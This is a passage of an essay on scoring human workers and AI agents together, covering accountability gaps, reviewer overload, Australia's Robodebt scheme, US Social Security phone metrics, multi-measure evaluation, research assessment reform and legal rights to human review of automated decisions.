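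Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between the party people feel is responsible and the party they can hold responsible. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, gives an example from their interviews. When something goes wrong at one organisation, staff ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. If Kevin refused the widower's claim, asking that might help someone repair the software. But it wouldn't give the widower anyone who could reverse the decision, and it would let the manager who approved Kevin's work avoid explaining why.

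*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes a seemingly opposite effect: working with AI makes people feel more responsible than working with a coworker does. Its first experiment asked people to imagine assessing loan applications with either an AI or a coworker, then rate their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The two ideas could both be right. A coworker can share the blame in a way that software normally can't, and Wiles et al. saw blame shift when the software had a coworker's title in a company that took such titles seriously.

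The experiment tested a shared job category, not a shared metric, since none of the managers saw ALEX-3's output or cost next to a person's. The label also had no effect on whether managers preferred to spend money on the AI system or on hiring people. In the "AI tool" group, nearly nine in ten chose the AI system. So the study offers some evidence that treating AI as a member of staff weakens checking, but no evidence that it leads to more displacement. A dashboard that ranks caseworkers and AI agents together might weaken checking in the same way, but researchers would have to test that separately.

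### More output than anyone can check

Even a manager who feels fully responsible has limited time. The benefits office's AI agent closes 300 cases a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer with seven hours can check 42 of them, or 14%. If the agent got 30 cases wrong that day, a reviewer who picked cases at random and never missed an error would catch about four, and the other 26 would go uncorrected. Adding a second agent would halve the share of cases the reviewer can check, but the office could still truthfully say that a person reviews its AI's work. The problem is larger at Anthropic, where engineers couldn't read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else.

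Choosing cases more carefully helps. If 42 of the 300 decisions are refusals, the reviewer can check every one, though checking only refusals would miss claimants whom the agent approved but underpaid.

Automating easy cases doesn't necessarily free people to do more checking, because the remaining cases may take up most of their time. Suppose 80 easy cases take staff five minutes each and 20 hard ones take 30 minutes each, a total of 1,000 minutes. AI takes over the easy cases, but staff spend 320 minutes checking them, at four minutes each. The hard cases still take 600 minutes, and correcting and maintaining the system takes another 100. Staff now spend 1,020 minutes on the same 100 cases, even though AI handles 80% of them. Canale argues more generally that automation saves labour only if exceptions, checking, correction and maintenance stay below a threshold.

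Reviewers may also have good reasons of their own not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against what they personally stand to gain. Such workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even when AI gets better at the task and nobody is biased or lazy. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a careful check takes t minutes longer than a quick approval and catches every error, and each error that slips through causes the reviewer L minutes of trouble on average. If the AI gets a share e of cases wrong, checking is worth the reviewer's time only when

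eL > t

Suppose each missed error causes the reviewer 60 minutes of trouble (L = 60) and each check takes 9 minutes (t = 9). When the AI gets 30% of cases wrong, skipping a check causes the reviewer 18 minutes of trouble on average, so the reviewer checks everything and no errors reach claimants. When a better AI gets only 10% wrong, skipping a check causes 6 minutes of trouble on average, which is less than the time a check takes, so the reviewer stops checking. Claimants then get a worse service from the better AI, because 10 errors in every 100 cases now reach them.

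The model also explains how similar people can behave very differently. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who needs 5.9 extra minutes for a check will check every case, and one who needs 6.1 will check none. If the office ranks reviewers by cases cleared per day, each minute spent on a check counts against them more, so they stop checking sooner. The calculation includes harm to the claimant only if the office makes it part of L, for example by tracing successful appeals to the person who approved the decision.

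The formula leaves out real reviewers' consciences and professional pride, but many people still admit to passing on work they haven't properly checked. Confluence (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. They spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, and 69% of those who used AI admitted to passing on output they couldn't stand behind. That output ranged from work they couldn't explain to work they believed was wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they knowingly passed on mistakes. But even passing on work they can't explain matters in a benefits office, because the caseworker then can't tell a claimant the reason for a decision.

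Wiles recommends naming a human owner for every AI agent to answer for whatever it does. This formally closes the gap between perceived and enforceable responsibility, but an owner with 84 seconds to review each case has little control over the decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The owner takes the blame, which protects the managers who decided how many cases one person should review.

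### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows what can happen when a benefits agency removes human checks to save money. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that welfare recipients reported with their tax records, and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, looking for evidence of what each person had actually earned.

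The department began piloting a replacement for this process in 2015 and launched an online system in September 2016. The system sent a notice to the recipient, who had to explain the mismatch, in some cases with payslips from as far back as 2010. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights in which the person might have earned it, and used the result to calculate a debt. The department could then send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

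Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then loses the job and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 earned in a fortnight. This person owes nothing because they earned nothing while on benefits. But averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if the person had earned $1,000 in each. The benefit would then have been only $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bills the person for $5,850.

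The $1,000 average is accurate, but the person didn't earn that amount in any fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Under the old process, an officer would often have caught the mistake by seeing that the payslips stopped in December.

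In its 2015 budget, the government expected the measure to save $1.7 billion over five years. Such a forecast doesn't distinguish debts people owed from debts they didn't. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the proposal that went to ministers never mentioned income averaging or any legal obstacle to it, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the proposal misleading. The scheme cost about $565 million more than it saved, and the Commission wrote of "the unreality of its projected savings".

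The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices were among the witnesses at the Royal Commission.

Recipients could appeal, and some won, but a successful appeal did not change how the department treated other people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though many tribunal decisions rejected the use of income averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The department abandoned the scheme only in November 2019, when a court case forced it to concede that debts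 based on income averaging were unlawful. A $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

Robodebt supports part of the proposed chain. The department pursued a savings figure, removed the staff who would have checked each case, and became less answerable to the people it served. But it did not score people against machines, and it still had plenty of human staff. Keeping people in an institution doesn't make it answerable if their careers depend on staying quiet. In the preface to the report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes how far public servants would go to please ministers on a "quest for savings", and refers to dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

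Because people were involved, there was someone to investigate. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a report of more than 400 pages on the conduct of six people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the department developed the scheme. Investigators could ask each of them what they had known and when. If AI agents had written the advice and approved the proposal, the logs might have been more complete, but investigators would still have had to find the people who chose to rely on the agents.

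### Counting calls to Social Security

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports a single figure for customers served by phone, combining callers helped by employees with callers handled by an automated system. That figure was 68 million in the year to September 2025, up 65% from the year before.

Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the Social Security Administration's (SSA) figures on waiting times and asked for an audit. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, but it also shows that the figures left out a lot.

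The agency's headline measure, the average speed of answer, was about 15 minutes for the year. Callers who accepted the first offer of a callback counted as having waited zero minutes. Those who stayed on hold waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), and those who took a callback waited an average of 109. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people on hold and made 23.8 million callbacks, so the average wait to speak to an employee was roughly

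(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so 95 minutes somewhat overstates the burden, but counting the wait as zero understates it by much more. About 25 million other calls ended without any service, and none of the averages include the time those callers spent waiting.

Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so somebody who asked about a replacement card and an office address counted twice. It has since corrected this. In its survey of callers who had spoken to an employee, 87% of those who replied said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. It doesn't survey people who dealt only with the automated system, so a pensioner who gave up on the chatbot after one useless answer could still count as a customer served.

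Automation also seems to account for all the growth in customers served. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in the earlier year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, or some 31 million more calls over the full year. The total rose by only about 27 million, so employees appear to have helped roughly 4 million fewer callers. This is a rough estimate because the auditors didn't check the earlier year's data.

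The agency has a reasonable defence. The Social Security Administration (2025) credits technology and self-service options for much of the improvement, and the more demanding measures also improved. Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback from 152 minutes to 62. If a chatbot can tell someone the status of a claim, employees have more time for people with harder problems. But employees probably contributed a good deal to the improvement too. The average speed of answer, a measure of waiting time, fell by 44% in July, when the agency moved about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the phones. The auditors did not examine how this affected visitors to those offices.

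In the same month, the agency stopped publishing waiting times for callbacks and for people on hold. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that it had changed the metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling, Nextgov reports. Callers and their representatives lost the figures they would have needed to complain about the wait, and got those figures back only through a senator's request and an audit.

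### When a machine is easier to hold to account

Officials can be arbitrary too, and numbers have long helped outsiders restrain them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust them. Nineteenth-century French state engineers were excellent mathematicians, but they had enough prestige to rely on their own judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, faced suspicion from railways, power companies and rival agencies, so it came to justify its projects with increasingly uniform rules for comparing costs and benefits. Its engineers could still manipulate the results, but opponents could now check the sums and challenge the assumptions, which is much harder to do with an expert's opinion.

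Porter also saw the danger, and wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Robodebt fits that description. But its victims also benefited from the use of numbers, because lawyers and journalists could check the averaging themselves and show that it was wrong. If an officer had judged that a recipient seemed dishonest, lawyers and journalists would have had no calculation to check.

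When the American Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, the person can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who listens to the claimant and gives written reasons. But the outcome can depend heavily on which judge the claimant happens to get. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points from one judge to another. An AI system that treated similar claims alike would be fairer to many claimants, provided it wasn't consistently wrong.

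Speed is also part of answerability. A hearing in 14 months is little help to someone who can't pay this month's rent. An AI agent could decide sooner and explain the decision as many times as the claimant asks. The Royal Commission into Robodebt left open the use of automation. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it wanted the government to work out what automation "when done well" requires.

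Replacing staff with AI can make an office more answerable if claimants can more easily find out the real reason for a decision, can reach someone with the power to change it, and get what they are owed sooner. An AI agent can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match what led to its decision, but the office can test the explanation by running the claim again with one fact changed. If the widower's claim succeeds once his wife's surname is spelled the same way throughout, the spelling was the problem. The office can't test a caseworker this way, because the caseworker would remember the case. A legal right to human review would also help the widower, so long as the reviewer had more than 84 seconds and could overrule the agent.

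Software can also make one complaint help many people. Suppose mismatched surnames have wrongly stalled 200 claims and only the widower complains. An office of thirty caseworkers would probably fix his claim and never find the other 199. An automated office could search its records for the same mismatch that afternoon and fix all 200, but it would need someone whose job was to order the search and who wouldn't suffer for reporting 200 mistakes. Australia's Department of Human Services had the records to run a similar search after the first tribunal decisions against income averaging, but it kept sending out debt notices.

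## Safeguards on how scores are made and used

### Refusing the comparison

People who distrust a common score can refuse to be scored, which would block the first step in the proposed chain. Refusal often achieves little. For example, U.S. News & World Report kept ranking American law schools that withdrew from its rankings. But people in Arizona who refused to put a price on their land helped stop a dam.

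From the 1940s the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the American West, wanted to build Orme Dam near Phoenix, where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. The reservoir would have flooded most of the small Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 350 Yavapai people. Wendy Espeland, who worked for a year on the Bureau's study of the dam, told the story in her book *The Struggle for Water* (1998). According to her earlier article *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994), the Bureau's plans didn't mention the Yavapai for the first thirty years. The Bureau began to consider them only because the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies report the effects of their projects and compare them with alternatives.

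The Bureau's newer staff, including planners and sociologists, hoped that a rational method would settle the dispute. They put prices on the economic effects of each plan and turned the public's preferences into numbers. They also scored each plan for social well-being, weighing the forced removal of the Yavapai against benefits such as fewer floods.

The Yavapai did not think their land belonged on any such scale. "You don't sell your mother," a teenager said. The method also compared only the future consequences of each plan, so it left out the past. The government had forced the Yavapai off an earlier reservation in 1875, and Theodore Roosevelt had later promised that they could keep this one, but breaking that promise was hard to count as a future consequence. Officials often mistook the Yavapai's refusal to sell for a negotiating tactic. Dobbin (1999), in a review of *The Struggle for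 Water*, writes that the newer staff thought the Yavapai were holding out for more money.

In 1976 the community voted by about two to one against selling. In September 1981 nearly 100 members walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol, and later that year the interior secretary, James Watt, decided against the dam.

The Yavapai had a good deal of help in stopping the Orme dam. The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai* reported in October 1981 that a dam on an uninhabited stretch of another river would provide essentially the same flood protection and water storage. That plan would cost $746 million, $18 million less than Orme. Espeland thinks the Bureau would surely have built Orme without an acceptable alternative, and that it drew up this one only because the law required it to. The Yavapai also had allies with their own objections, who included taxpayers'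 groups and environmentalists who wanted to protect bald eagles. A committee that advised the governor recommended the other plan because it cost less and because Orme would harm the Yavapai and bring years of lawsuits.

A cheaper alternative doesn't always stop a dam. Kinzua Dam also had workable, less costly alternatives, and a treaty protected the Seneca land in New York that it would flood, but President Kennedy turned down the Seneca's final appeal. In 1964 workers dug up Seneca graves and moved them ahead of the rising water. Congress had not yet passed the law that later made the Bureau publicly compare Orme with other plans.

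The Bureau's own figures helped too. McCool, in another review of *The Struggle for Water*, credits the outcome to a small tribe and "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats". The Yavapai thought the study misrepresented them, but most agreed to long interviews, and the community also made its own case through the press and the march. They did accept money for some of their water. In 1990 they won rights to 36,000 acre-feet a year, and they lease part of it to Phoenix, according to High Country News.

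Caseworkers who refused to appear on a dashboard beside AI agents would be in a weaker position. In the earlier example, the benefits office still saved £7 a case by using AI after paying for review and corrections, so respecting their refusal would cost it money. If the office stops advertising caseworker posts, there will be no caseworkers to refuse. Refusal might work better for one part of the job, such as hearing people who are about to lose their income, because claimants might support it and the office would lose less money. Institutions sometimes leave some things out of a common measure. *The incommensurables* (2019), a study of the European Central Bank's stress test for banks, found that regulators preferred a common measure but let some categories stay outside it because this helped regulation.

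### Several measures instead of one total

An office can also measure several things without combining them into a single score. This addresses the second link, where managers choose by the score, because it makes them look at what they would give up with each choice.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes two hypothetical firms that install identical AI agents. Both halve the human hours needed for each unit of output and increase their profits, so ordinary financial measures rank them about equally. One firm dismisses people quickly, uses AI to monitor those who remain and tells them its plans only after the decisions are final. The other makes the change in stages, shares the profits, shortens working hours and lets staff contest automated decisions. Ruan would report a profile for each firm, with separate entries for matters such as people's health, financial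 security, relationships and control over their own lives.

Ruan's second firm treats people better in every respect, so the profile makes the choice easy. Real managers more often have to choose between plans that are each better at something. Suppose the benefits office has two:

| Plan | Claims decided within a week | Claimants who can reach a person the same day |
|---|---|---|
| More AI agents | 95% | 60% |
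| More caseworkers | 75% | 90% |

If the office simply adds the percentages, the caseworkers' plan wins by 165 to 155. If it counts speed double, the AI agents' plan wins by 250 to 240. The plans tie when speed counts one and a half times as much as reaching a person. The office meant to keep these measures separate, but a weight sets how much of one makes up for less of the other, so whoever chooses the weight can decide which plan wins.

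Managers who never write down any weights still use them. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 200 people to act as managers and assign tasks to either an AI system or a human worker. Participants saw how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with other work. The researchers then fitted the model

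ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(x_H − x_A) + de

where p is the chance that a participant picks the human, x_H and x_A are the accuracy of the human and the AI, and e is the human's enjoyment. The ratio b/d gives the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. It came to about 3.5, so a manager would give up 10 points of accuracy for about 35 points of enjoyment.

In a second experiment, with 600 people, the rate rose from 3.0 for low-stakes tasks to 6.1 for high-stakes ones. The projects were imaginary, and real managers may use other rates. But the participants clearly had an exchange rate, and it changed without any announcement. Collins and colleagues also gave the choices to 21 language models. When the stakes were high, 11 of them chose almost entirely by accuracy. An office that let AI assign its work could therefore record staff welfare in a separate column that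 had no effect on any important decision.

Ruan's main protection against this is a set of floors, which are minimum standards a plan must meet whatever its total score. If the office required that 80% of claimants could reach a person the same day, it would reject the AI agents' plan however much it valued speed. But an office that wanted the AI agents could set the floor at 55%. Among plans that clear the floor, the choice again depends on the weights. Ruan accepts that no formula can supply the right weights or floors, and wants institutions to disclose the ones they choose and let the people affected challenge them.

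Avoiding money as the unit doesn't help much either. *Value Plurality and Multifunctional Commensuration in Organisation* (Roth, Sales and Valentinov, 2025) describes the German foundation that compensated children harmed by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. A medical classification gave each child a number of "damage points", and a table converted the points into money, from 2,500 marks for fewer than 5 points to 25,000 marks and a monthly pension for 80 or more. In this case the conversion was the whole purpose, since it got the families paid. But if the benefits office awarded caseworkers points for listening, a later manager would need only a similar table to put a price on listening.

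### Limiting what a score may decide

Institutions can keep a score but forbid certain uses of it. This safeguard acts mainly on the third link, where choices turn into rules. Universities have tried it for more than a decade. Many used to judge researchers by the impact factor of the journals that published them, roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive. A few heavily cited articles can account for much of that average, so it is a poor guide to any single article.

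The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, asks institutions not to use journal-based measures in hiring, promotion or funding. The *Leiden Manifesto* (2015), by Diana Hicks and colleagues, sets out ten principles, including that numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it and that researchers should be able to check the data about themselves. The European Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment followed in 2022. Its signatories, now more than 700 organisations, promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and report on their progress.

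There is little evidence that hiring has changed much. In a 2019 study, Erin McKiernan and colleagues examined promotion and tenure documents from 129 American and Canadian universities. The impact factor or a close equivalent appeared in the documents of 40% of the research-intensive universities. Of all the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it. A study of promotion policies from 121 countries, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that quantitative measures were still popular. Neither study compared institutions before and after they signed anything. Written policies also don't fully show how committees decide, since a committee that has given up the impact factor can still be swayed by a famous journal's name.

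When Utrecht University said in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, more than 150 Dutch academics objected that the university's decisions would become more arbitrary. They had a point, because a young researcher without influential friends may do better when judged by a crude public number than by a professor's private opinion.

In theoretical computer science, AI has recently made paper counts a much worse guide to researchers' ability. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out experimental rules for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. The STOC committee worries that people can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are made public with the authors' names. STOC's call for papers also requires every author to be human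 and to take responsibility for the work.

Each paper also needs a video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and explain the main ideas in 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The cap hasn't kept submissions down. The previous two conferences each had about 800, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665. There might have been more without the cap, but a limit on each person doesn't limit how many people submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one, and its submissions still tripled to 60,000, by STOC's count.

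The videos look more promising because they test understanding directly. If every video lasted half an hour and one member of the 99-person committee watched each one, every member would spend a little over eight hours watching. But reviewers don't have to watch them, and the committee won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to tell how well the videos work.

A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar for hiring, in a statement quoted by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in his blog post *How Will We Judge?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example by asking them to explain the work at a blackboard.

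A limit of three greatly weakens the incentive to produce papers in bulk, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose the quality of a candidate's papers is spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and the candidate submits the best three of n. Their average quality is then expected to be

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The score is 0.82 with 10 papers and 0.90 with 20, so doubling the number of papers raises it by only about a tenth, whereas a simple count would double. Someone who used AI to write 100 papers would still have an advantage over someone who wrote three, unless the questions at the blackboard exposed it.

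The committee also has to read the three works. Fortnow repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count". As a department chair, he once asked candidates for a single paper, and he isn't sure it was always read. The benefits office could likewise read five complete case files before deciding whether to replace a caseworker. If the widower's file were among them, it would be a fifth of the evidence instead of one closed case among thousands.

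### Letting the people served choose the measures

The Bureau of Reclamation asked the public for its preferences only after the Bureau's experts had settled the categories. Espeland argues that the law gave the Yavapai an unprecedented chance to take part but no control over the terms. Claimants would have the same problem if the benefits office surveyed them about a dashboard it had already designed. To affect the first link of the chain, they would have to help decide what the office measures.

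Patients have done this in medical research. Trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis used to focus on measures such as pain, swollen joints and blood tests. In 2002 patients joined a conference of OMERACT, an international group that recommends what such trials should measure, and told the researchers how much fatigue affected them. The group later recommended measuring fatigue too.

Letting claimants choose the measures wouldn't necessarily protect caseworkers. The AI agent might do very well on the number of days until the first correct payment, while caseworkers might do better on how easily claimants can reach someone able to reverse a decision. Either measure would make the office more answerable than a count of closed cases would.

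Asking people whether they are satisfied is a weaker method. In a 2012 study of more than 50,000 American adults, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied quarter of patients were 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period than the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for their health. This shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether a service is doing people good. A claimant, for example, may like a friendly chatbot that has underpaid them. The study doesn't show that pleasing patients harms them, since seriously ill people may get more attention from their doctors.

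The office would also have to find the people who gave up, whom the US Social Security Administration's survey of callers left out. If 90 of every 100 claimants have simple claims and care mostly about speed, their votes could remove the one measure that would have shown how the office treated the widower. The office could prevent this by reserving some measures for people with complicated claims.

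### When comparison helps people

Common measures have also helped people with little power. In 1974 the state of Washington had consultants score its jobs on knowledge and skills, mental demands, accountability and working conditions. Jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than equally scored jobs held mostly by men. A union sued and won in 1983, then lost on appeal in 1985, but the state agreed to a settlement that included about $100 million in raises. In Britain, Julie Hayward, a cook at the Cammell Laird shipyard, won the same terms as its painters, joiners and insulation engineers in 1988, after an independent expert rated her work as equal in value to theirs.

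Employers had benefited from the belief that such different jobs couldn't be compared. In the earlier model's terms, the claims moved some of the women's unmeasured value u into m. The points could still miss a lot. Critics, including the sociologist Joan Acker, argued that such schemes undervalued skills common in women's jobs, such as dealing with people in distress.

These cases are only a partial precedent for comparisons with AI. Comparing a cook with a joiner raised the cook's pay because the joiner earned more, but a £20 caseworker looks expensive next to a £2 AI agent, even if the scheme gives full credit for every skill.

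Blind assessment is more likely to carry over to scoring people and AI together, because it removes irrelevant information whoever is being judged. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse found in 2000 that women were more likely to get through the early rounds of orchestra auditions when they played behind a screen, although the estimates were imprecise. For a 2017 computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had two reviewers judge each paper with the authors' names and two without. The reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies.

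STOC gives up the protection of anonymity when it names authors and puts them on video. A reviewer may judge a talk by an unknown student with a strong accent more harshly than the same explanation from a famous professor. The committee evidently decided that checking whether authors understood their papers was worth this risk, but it could keep some of the benefit of anonymity by having reviewers judge each paper before learning who wrote it.

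Hiding information doesn't always help the people it is meant to help. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon published in 2015, removing names from CVs made employers less likely to interview minority candidates. One possible reason is that employers who knew a candidate's background made allowances for gaps in the CV.

A fair test can also show that AI does a job worse than people assume. In 2025 METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced software developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the result is no guide to current ones. But without the test, the developers and their employers would have gone on believing that AI had sped up the work.

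The benefits office could run its own test by randomly assigning similar claims to caseworkers and AI agents, then having reviewers check the decisions without knowing who made them. Suppose the caseworkers got 4% wrong and the agents 8%. With 200 claims each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 claims each, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points, and the caseworkers could show the manager that their lower error rate was unlikely to be due to chance.

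## Rights and powers that a score cannot override

A fair test could also favour the AI agents. If they made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers at a lower price, better measurement would strengthen the case for replacing people, and the widower could still be among the few whose claims the agents got wrong. Lawmakers, courts and unions have given some people rights and powers that hold whatever the score. These offer little protection if someone approves the machine's decisions without examining them, and they may not last if institutions that respect them lose business to those that don't.

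### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

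The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, since a bank could let software score every applicant and have a clerk approve the results. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still cover an AI agent's refusal that a caseworker has signed, if the caseworker nearly always follows the agent.

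Governments have been loosening the rule. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most important decisions if they inform the person, hear objections and offer human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the aims people give for that right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts".

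### What a human reviewer adds

Some doubts are about whether there should be a right to a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications: that people decide more accurately, that those affected have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines don't treat people as individuals or reason properly, and that automated decisions harm society more widely, for example by shifting power. Huq finds that none supports a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

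Two of Huq's examples show why the question is hard. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. But in Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and no one found the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

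Huq would still not let machines make morally charged judgements or judge anything that lacks a good measure. For instance, Huq would not let machines evaluate employees if nothing tracks their job performance well. That would protect the caseworker from an automated appraisal based on the number of cases closed, but not from a cheaper competitor.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the common premise that people make such bad decisions that machines must do better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But these help a claimant only if the human reviewer has the time and inclination to weigh them.

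The evidence on human reviewers is discouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and none of those defined it precisely. Green also reviewed research on how people oversee algorithms. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they were right. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the software had recommended for release. Training and explicit instructions to check didn't eliminate people's tendency to defer to machines, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong answers more.

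Much of this research concerns older prediction tools, and Green also cites child welfare staff who caught many of an algorithm's errors. Still, a reviewer can do harm as well as good. Suppose an AI agent gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches a share h of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is

e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

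Suppose the agent gets 5% of cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. Reviewing every case then slightly raises the error rate, to 5.35%. But if the reviewer sees only the claimants who object, and the agent got 40% of their cases wrong, review cuts the error rate among them to about 22%. Human review therefore does much more good when it is used for people who think the agent has wronged them.

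*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process. Its weakness, as Green points out, is that people have to know about the right and use it after the harm has happened. This will be easier for people with money and confidence. Levesque (2024) describes an "analog privilege" in legal services and online moderation, where the well-off get human attention and everyone else gets software. The widower would benefit more if the office phoned everyone whose claim it had refused.

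### European rules on AI at work

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Its reviewers must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, reviewers might approve the software's decisions out of fear for their jobs, a problem Article 22 does not address.

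Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through apps in the EU don't have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

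Companies may also avoid the directive by using subcontractors. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes this as a structural problem in German food delivery. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, wants platforms to employ their riders directly, which would stop companies from undercutting rivals by hiring through subcontractors.

The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary workplaces, treating AI as high-risk when employers use it for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation or performance monitoring, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains. Employers will have to tell workers before using such systems and assign competent people to oversee them. The high-risk rules also cover AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits, so they would protect both the caseworker and the widower.

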